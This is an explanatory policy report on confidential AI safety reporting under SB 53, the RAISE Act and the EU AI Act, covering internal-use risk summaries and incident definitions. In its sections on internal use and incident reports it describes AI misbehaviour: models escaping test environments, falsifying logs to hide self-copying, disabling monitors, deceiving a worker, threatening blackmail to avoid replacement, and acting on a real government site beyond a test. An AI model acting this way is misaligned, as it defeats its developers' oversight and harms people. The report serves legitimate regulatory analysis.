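# Confidential Safety Reports to Regulators under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

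## What the three laws cover and why some reports are private

The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all require developers of the most capable AI models to assess and report on the models' severe risks. Developers post some of the resulting documents on their websites, sometimes with passages redacted, and send others confidentially to a government office.

California's rules show the split most clearly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for assessing and containing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much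 of that report is basic (release date, languages, intended uses), but a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Two other documents go only to the state, through the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers of any size report critical safety incidents, which cover certain actual harms and certain cases of a model deceiving its own developer. Both documents are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act.

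A California developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This provision doesn't require the developer to send the redacted passages to Cal OES, so the state may see less of them than of a confidential filing.

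A description of a redaction can also lack detail. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed. SB 53's redaction rules apply to developers, not outside evaluators, but a developer describing a redaction under the statute will face the same difficulty.

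### The three laws

The EU AI Act dates from 2024 and is by far the broadest of the three laws. It regulates many uses of AI, and only a small part of it concerns general-purpose models. Companies that provide these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies what else its signatories send the office, including their full safety framework, a document that large California developers must post online.

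Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since the start of 2026. Private reports under the law go to Cal OES, the state's disaster agency, whose first annual summary of the incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027. California may go further. In November 2026 the governor's office released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

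New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer has had to file anything under it. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with California's law and a later one in Illinois as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

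### Who has to report, and on what

California and New York use the same two tests. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a company that has trained one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California's definition includes a company that intends to use that much computing, so the law can apply to a developer before its model is finished.

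A company's obligations depend on its revenue. In California, only large frontier developers must publish a framework and send the quarterly summary to Cal OES. Smaller ones must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised it, among many other changes, to address opponents' concerns.

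The EU applies no revenue test when classifying these models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold, so the number is less decisive in Europe than in California.

What a California developer has to assess is "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

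- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from software that included the model only incidentally. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, thousands of small AI-run frauds would fall outside the definition even if the losses totaled well over $1 billion.

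The statute does not define "internal use", so its meaning comes from the contrast with deployment, which the statute defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. (Lending a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment.) Internal use is thus a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether before a release or with no release planned. A developer that uses a model only internally, for example to write code for its next model, does not have to produce a transparency report on it, because that duty begins with deployment. The quarterly summary is the only routine document that would report the developer's findings about such a model to the state.

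### How training operations add up

SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model. A model could therefore cross the threshold through later training, even after its release.

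A business that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the business itself has used or intends to use.

The definition leaves it unclear whether some models near the computing threshold are covered. It counts all "integer or floating-point operations" alike, although modern chips perform low-precision operations much faster than high-precision ones. It also does not mention abandoned trial runs or the computing used to produce training data for one model with another.

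### Capable models below the line

In December 2026, a disclosure from Anthropic made the threshold of 10^26 operations look high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

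The figure seems to include reinforcement learning, which counts under SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the number includes training after the first stage. That would make it roughly comparable with the statutory total. However, the statement covers only "most" models, and another commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. The statement also does not settle the legal status of any particular model.

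Under SB 53, training one model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if most of its models are small. But the framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and incident reports are required only for its frontier models. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to do any of this for that model, however capable the model was. The statute encourages incident reports about other general-purpose models but does not require them. In the EU, the same model would be at nine times the threshold. A developer may choose to treat all its leading models alike, but California could not require it to.

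Within weeks of SB 53's passage, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could allow more capable and riskier models to fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an existing example. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, even though US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

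Lowering the number could burden smaller developers and favor rich laboratories, which is why David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected in late November 2026 to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his point that the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later considerably weakens that comparison, because if Anthropic advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, some leading models are less than ten times above the proposed cutoff. The worry about small companies is more serious, though a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

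By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can check. A count of training operations is fairly easy for companies to predict, since they plan their own training runs, but harder for outsiders to verify. Nesov, who estimates training computation from prices and hardware, had put one family of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he lowered his estimate after Kaplan's post.

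The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The threshold therefore stays at 10^26 until the Legislature changes it.

### "Trust but verify", and the official case for privacy

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, and the group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month to follow the report's recommendations. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the new version as building on the report's "trust, but verify"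 approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the government lets them design their own risk management and has them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then get the means to check the companies' claims. The approach is meant for cases where early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave society exposed. The companies' reports are supposed to provide evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* also credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

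Legislators weakened SB 53's verification provisions before enacting it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to Cal OES. The Assembly committee lists both among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, so confidential reporting of internal-use risk was a compromise.

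California's constitution requires the Legislature to explain any limit on access to public records. The Legislature justified keeping incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports confidential by finding that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Elsewhere in SB 53, trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity and national security are grounds for redacting published documents and limit what Cal OES may include in its annual summary.

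## California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies usually use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

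SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so these reports may not cover internal use before deployment. Until then, the state depends on the quarterly summaries that large frontier developers send to Cal OES.

### Why internal use can be dangerous

An internal model often has more access than any customer would give it. Companies use their models to write and review code, monitor security and run experiments, so a model may be able to reach the training infrastructure, the safety tests for other models, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model that misbehaved with this access could corrupt its successor's training data or copy its own weights out of the company. Both would be hard to undo, and the corruption might also be hard to notice.

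The other danger is that an employee with access to a powerful unreleased model could misuse it or steal it, perhaps for a foreign government. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Such trials are a sensible way to measure risk, but they require a version of the model that would be dangerous if someone misused or stole it.

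Outsiders have little chance to catch any of this, because the independent testers, journalists and millions of users who find faults in a public model have no access to one that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use is "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its models today determines which products exist later, and when. People who never use the internal model may still use models descended from it. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as AI takes over more AI research, since a company may not want to sell competitors a model that speeds up their work.

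In a November 2026 announcement arguing for stricter rules, the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The announcement does not include the number of unreleased models involved. The incidents may still be relevant to internal use, because test environments are usually inside a company and a model may spend a lot of time in one before the public hears of it.

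### The wording of the duty

SB 53's reporting requirement for internal use is a single sentence, section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code. As enacted, it requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

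The statute does not define "summary". The full assessment stays with the company, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand it. The law also does not require the company to keep the assessment, since the five-year retention rule applies only to documents that developers publish with redactions. If Cal OES doubted a summary two years later, the company might no longer have the full assessment.

"Any assessment" can mean every assessment the company makes, or whatever assessment it happens to have made. On both readings, a developer with three assessments must report on all three, including any it carried out voluntarily. If it has none, the sentence doesn't require it to carry one out or to tell Cal OES that there is nothing to summarize. So if a quarter passes without a filing, the agency can't easily tell whether the company broke the law or did no assessment. Delaney and colleagues interpret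 the sentence as requiring developers to report on internal-use risks every three months. This goes further than the wording, though it may well be what legislators wanted.

The quarterly summary also covers only risks from *internal use*, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. An assessment of whether foreign hackers could steal stored weights is arguably about storage, so a company could leave it out. The company also would not need to report that AI now does most of its research, unless it connected that finding to an incident large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Many people worried about internal use would want the state to know about the finding anyway.

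The developer has most of the control over timing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, which only has to be "reasonable", a word the statute does not define. A company might propose to file twice a year, or after each major model. Filing twice a year seems easy to defend if its models change slowly, but much harder if it replaces its best internal model every two months. The provision ends with "written updates, as appropriate", which could refer to changes in the schedule or to new information about the risk. If it covers only the schedule, a company that discovers something alarming the day after filing can wait until the next filing date, unless a critical safety incident has occurred.

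### How little a summary may contain

SB 53 does not specify what a quarterly summary must contain. The form for incident reports, by contrast, must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. For the summaries, the law requires only that Cal OES set up a way to submit them confidentially. In its analysis of the final bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for developers' frameworks and transparency reports. The law sets none for quarterly summaries either.

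Cal OES's public *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal for submitting critical safety incident reports and "periodic summaries" of internal-use assessments. The page reproduces the statutory sentence on the summaries but provides no template or list of topics to cover.

A two-page filing would probably satisfy the text of SB 53 if it named the models assessed, the kinds of risk considered and the company's conclusion that each risk was acceptably low. It might leave out which tests the company ran, how the models scored and what access they had. Without those details, an expert could not judge whether the company's conclusion was justified.

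Under SB 53, frontier developers may not make false or misleading claims, on any point that matters, about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. The prohibition is not expressly limited to public statements, so a summary that reported good test results and hid bad ones could break the law. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This rule may also encourage companies to write less. In the comments under tlevin's *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law requires them to discuss it, since they have to publish frameworks and risk assessments. That reply is fairly convincing for the public documents, whose topics the statute lists, but less so for the quarterly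 summaries, where a company could still file a summary after a cautious lawyer had cut nearly everything from it.

### Must the developer do an assessment at all?

The best argument that it must comes from another part of the law. A large frontier developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

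If a company promises in its framework to assess every new model before engineers use it widely, it must do those assessments and include each one in a summary to Cal OES. If it promises assessments only "where appropriate", it has agreed to much less. Delaney and colleagues likewise point out that the California and New York laws require companies to follow the plans they describe but set no minimum standard for those plans.

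A framework that promised no internal assessments would be risky to defend in court, but one with few and vaguely timed assessments probably would not be. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing" the risk from internal use, which seems to presuppose some assessing. The law also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, one of which is to give the government timely and accurate information. However, the Assembly committee described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", and "whether" suggests that a company could admit to not assessing something.

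A dispute over a public release has shown that much can depend on a framework's wording. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make this accusation because it could read the framework and knew the model had been released. If a model were used only internally, outsiders could still read the framework but would have no way to know whether the model existed.

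SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" in the phrase "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper warn that the blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could leave working internal systems outside the rules altogether. They also argue that regulators designed their criteria for distinct product releases, and that the criteria fit badly with systems that change continuously. For example, a company might start with ten researchers testing a model, give the model access to the codebase a month later and have it running experiments overnight by the summer, with no obvious day on which extensive use began.

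### What developers have said

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish an SB 53 compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic did not say when it announced the framework how its filings with Cal OES would be scheduled or what they would contain. When it endorsed the bill a few months earlier, Anthropic described the reporting duty as one to "confidentially disclose summaries of any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internally deployed models. This wording closely follows the statute, including the ambiguous "any".

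OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated framework under SB 53, is more limited on this point. Its risk assessment process covers the models OpenAI releases. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute lists circumvention of oversight as one example of an internal-use risk, so the framework seems to leave out others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help plan an attack. OpenAI does describe security measures against insiders, including staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and running models in isolated environments. But these measures don't commit it to assessing how much harm an insider could do with a particular model, which is the assessment that would lead to a summary.

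OpenAI's framework also contains no schedule for the Cal OES summaries. Its passage on external reporting deals with incidents. As part of its EU obligations, OpenAI separately commits to considering every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy alongside the one SB 53 requires. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Keeping the two policies separate lets a company promise more in the voluntary one without making every promise enforceable under SB 53. But if a company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of a frontier model under its voluntary policy, Cal OES should still get a summary of the assessment.

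Anthropic's voluntary public documents may contain more information than the confidential filing it must send the state. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February provides for Risk Reports and outside review of them. Anthropic says it publishes these reports online with some redactions, such as details about its training methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a redacted one from August 2026. Delaney and colleagues drew many of their recommendations from assessments that Anthropic and other leading developers had published. If one large developer can publish a redacted account of such risks, it is harder to argue that all such accounts must stay confidential. But Anthropic could stop publishing Risk Reports without breaking SB 53, unless it had also promised them in its compliance framework.

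As of early December 2026, no summary filed with Cal OES appears to be public. SB 53 does not prohibit developers from releasing their own summaries.

### Who can read a summary

Once a summary reaches Cal OES, section 22757.13(b) requires the agency to take "all necessary precautions" to protect it from unauthorized access and to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. Section 22757.13(f) exempts summaries from public-records requests, so a journalist can't use one to force the agency to hand over a summary. The need-to-know rule goes further by also restricting whom the agency can choose to share a summary with.

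SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers file, but not the quarterly summaries. The agency could therefore store the summaries without anyone studying them, though there is no sign that it intends to. It has some relevant expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there. But an official who reads a worrying summary has few clear options, because SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to order more tests, demand the full assessment or pause the model's use.

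From 1 January 2027, section 22757.13(g) requires an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that Cal OES has reviewed, but it does not mention internal-use summaries. The Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on disclosures from employees. The public won't learn even how many quarterly summaries arrived unless Cal OES decides that it can release the number.

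Legislators probably have little access to the summaries either. Section 22757.13(e) lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention the quarterly summaries. Courts often read such a list as excluding whatever it omits, and the need-to-know rule supports the same reading. The Governor could arguably still receive the summaries, since Cal OES is the Governor's own office and a senior aide might qualify as personnel with a need to know. It would be a stretch to apply that phrase to a state senator or a federal official.

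As a result, Cal OES can clearly send the federal government a report that a model has caused a disaster, but not a summary received three months earlier in which the developer described the risk of one. Lawmakers could still get the same information if an employee decided to make a protected report, which Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass on.

This fits poorly with the law's aim of gathering evidence for better policy later. The Legislature will have to decide whether to regulate internal use more strictly, and under the current text it may have to do so without seeing the only documents California collects on the subject. Cal OES could presumably still give lawmakers general advice based on what its staff have learned, but the statute doesn't specify how detailed that advice could be before it revealed a summary's contents.

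### A model used internally for five months

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model above the 10^26 threshold, starts using it internally on 12 January 2026 and releases it on 12 June. The developer has told Cal OES that it will file at the end of each calendar quarter. In its framework, it commits to assessing a model before extensive internal use and after any major upgrade.

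| Date in 2026 | Inside the company | Sent to Cal OES | New to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | After an assessment, engineers begin using the model on the company's code | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | Use continues | Summary of the January assessment | Nothing |
| 4 May | Further training makes the model more capable, and the company assesses it again | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 June | The company releases the model | Nothing | Transparency report |
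| 30 June | Use continues | Summary of the May assessment | Nothing |

Cal OES first hears about the model 11 weeks after engineers start using it, and about the upgraded version 18 days after the public release. If the company had chosen to file every six months, at the end of June and December, Cal OES would have received nothing before the release. If a model is used only inside the company for three weeks before release, as GPT-5 may have been, that whole period could fall between two quarterly filings.

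The public can read the company's general framework throughout, but learns nothing about this model for five months. In June, the transparency report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments that the company conducted on the model under its framework. Read literally, this requirement covers the January and May assessments of internal use. However, legislators chose confidential summaries over public disclosure for internal-use assessments, so the company might argue that it can leave them out. It could also redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Even a full account would come too late for outsiders to object to how the company had used the model.

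If the company decided in June to keep the model internal, it would not publish a transparency report. Cal OES would keep receiving summaries for as long as the company kept making assessments, but the public might never learn that the model existed.

### Proposals for fuller reports

Delaney and colleagues propose a much more demanding report, designed to suit the California, New York and EU rules together. The developer would make a "safety case", a structured argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. In it, the developer would assess whether a misbehaving model and a malicious insider each have the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

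Evidence about a model's means includes its scores on hard tests of research and hacking ability, and how much of the company's real engineering work it can do. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" experiments, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved, and a record of odd behavior during ordinary use, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. To address opportunity, the company would describe the model's permissions and the monitoring around it. Reports would also include the best counterarguments to the company's conclusion and explain why any expected evidence is missing. Such a report would be far more useful to a Cal OES official than a bare statement that risk is low.

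The three kinds of evidence won't hold up equally well. An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm gets weaker as models become more capable. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to rely increasingly on evidence about motive, which is the hardest to measure because models sometimes behave well in tests while pursuing other aims. Their standard of safety, that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, is also open to question. As public models become more dangerous, a company could meet that standard with an internal model that would have failed a year before.

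Their timetable would remove much of the delay in the example. A developer would report within 14 days when a new or upgraded model undermined its previous safety case, and quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up. Cal OES would have heard about the January model by 26 January and the upgraded version by 18 May, both well before the release. Routine reporting would also take less work, since a quarterly report on a model that hasn't materially changed could mostly reaffirm the last one.

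In their guide, Delaney and colleagues propose putting details of how a company screens staff and controls access in a confidential annex for the regulator, because those details could help a malicious insider. They consider the reporting on AI misbehavior more suitable for a public summary. SB 53 keeps both kinds of information confidential.

A company could adopt stricter assessment rules without waiting for the Legislature. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated for SB 53 in November, includes a section for internal-use risk reports and sample wording on when to run tests. Under that wording, a developer would run at least light tests with each doubling of effective computing power, after each later stage of training, and before giving a model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. METR presents the document as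 an example, not a recommendation. But if a large developer included that wording in its own SB 53 framework, it would have to follow it, and any resulting assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use would belong in its next summary to Cal OES.

The recommendations that the Governor's office released in November 2026 are not yet law, but they would leave companies fewer of these choices. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so outside testers would see a model before its release. They also call for transparency about automated AI research, and for a power to cap the development and use of AI that can design its own successor without human input.

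## California's critical safety incident reports and the annual summary

While the quarterly summaries cover harm that a model might do, SB 53's other confidential filing, the critical safety incident report, covers what has already gone wrong. Every frontier developer must file one after a qualifying incident, whatever its revenue and whether the model was public or used only inside the company. In its findings, the California Legislature called these reports essential for telling public authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The definition of an incident is narrow, and it will mostly determine how much the authorities learn.

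### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples below are invented, and each involves a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Kind of incident | Must someone be hurt? | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Yes: death or bodily injury | A gang steals the weights and uses its copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | A foreign spy agency copies the weights but has not used them |
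| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No: property damage above $1 billion is enough | A model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack that does $1.3 billion in damage | The same attack does $300 million in damage and injures nobody |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury | A model running laboratory robots ignores commands to stop, and a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist | The model ignores the same commands and wrecks $2 million of equipment in an empty room |
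| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | No | During ordinary coding work, a model falsifies its logs to hide an attempt to copy itself to an outside server | A model does this in a test that researchers designed to see whether it would |

SB 53 sets no minimum for "bodily injury", so a loss of control that causes one broken wrist is reportable. Property damage counts only at the catastrophic level. A model outside its developer's control could therefore destroy $900 million of property without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

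The injury requirement is especially awkward for stolen weights. A company may know that a thief has its model but have no way to find out what the thief does with it. SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the theft to Cal OES unless it learns that someone has died or been hurt as a result.

It's also unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen made with a model's expert help, and it kills 12 people when it could have killed thousands. The developer could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths never materialized. Cal OES could answer that the risk was that large and that the 12 deaths resulted from it. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, although SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally supports Cal OES's reading.

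A real case shows how much can fall outside the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. But the episode doesn't appear to be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because there was no injury and no sign that the model had tried to deceive Anthropic.

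### Deception without injury

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. It is reportable only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

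These conditions exclude some of the best-known examples of models misbehaving. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited two cases as evidence that models may evade human oversight. In the first, GPT-4 claimed during testing to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would help it past a puzzle meant to block bots. This case would not have been reportable because GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than OpenAI. In the second, researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. This case would not have been reportable because the researchers had staged the situation.

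Excluding staged tests makes sense because developers run them to find bad behavior, and a duty to report everything they find might discourage them from looking. But the exclusion doesn't cover all testing. If a company tests a model's hacking skills and the model falsifies the records its supervisors rely on, the company might still have to report the incident because it designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception.

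The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to apply. A model that falsely reports running a safety check has deceived its developer, but one false report hardly makes 50 deaths more likely. A model that secretly disables the software monitoring it is a much stronger case, even if it then does nothing harmful. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", and the developer makes the first judgment. If it decides that an event doesn't qualify, it doesn't have to record the decision or tell Cal OES. A large developer must at least describe in its public framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

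### How the definition shrank

The bill originally defined critical safety incidents much more broadly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, unauthorized access to a model's weights counted even if no one was hurt. A loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The spy agency's theft and the wrecked laboratory equipment would both have been reportable under that definition.

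By September, legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm, one of the changes the committee said addressed opponents' concerns. The opponents were partly right, because "unauthorized access" with no further condition could include an employee who opened the wrong folder, and many such reports would be of little use to a disaster agency. However, legislators could have excluded trivial access without excluding the theft of an entire model. A separate definition in SB 53, which applies to its protections for employees, still includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage.

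The committee said the reporting system was meant to identify potential harms and mitigate them "before escalating into catastrophes", but except in cases of deception, the final definition mostly requires that harm has already occurred. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says California still has work to do, including making sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

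### Filing a report

The Cal OES form must cover four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. For the third item, the statute requires much less than the "detailed description of the event" mentioned in the Assembly committee's analysis, and a paragraph might be enough. The required items don't include the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause or what the company has done since. Cal OES can presumably add such questions, because the statute specifies only what the form must include. A developer that left the extra questions blank could reasonably argue that it had still complied.

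SB 53 also doesn't say how a developer should investigate an incident. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state AI laws in general for requiring incident reports without requiring any particular investigation or the preservation of particular evidence. The omission matters most for deception, because the evidence may be mostly logs that a company would ordinarily delete after a while.

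A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a model deceived the developer in January and the developer discovers this on 3 March, the report is due by 18 March. But the statute doesn't define discovery. An engineer might notice falsified logs, and the company might then need three weeks to work out whether the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could say that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it reached that conclusion.

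The provision on amended reports weakens that argument. A developer that learns more after its initial report may file an amended one, which suggests that legislators expected first reports to be incomplete. But amending is optional, so a developer that later finds the incident was worse than it thought has no express duty to update its report.

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, but can choose whether to review reports from members of the public. The law sets no deadline for reviewing developers' reports and doesn't describe what the review involves.

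### The 24-hour rule

If a developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This doesn't have to be Cal OES. The Assembly committee explained that other authorities may be able to respond more quickly, and that a developer that alerts them must still report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

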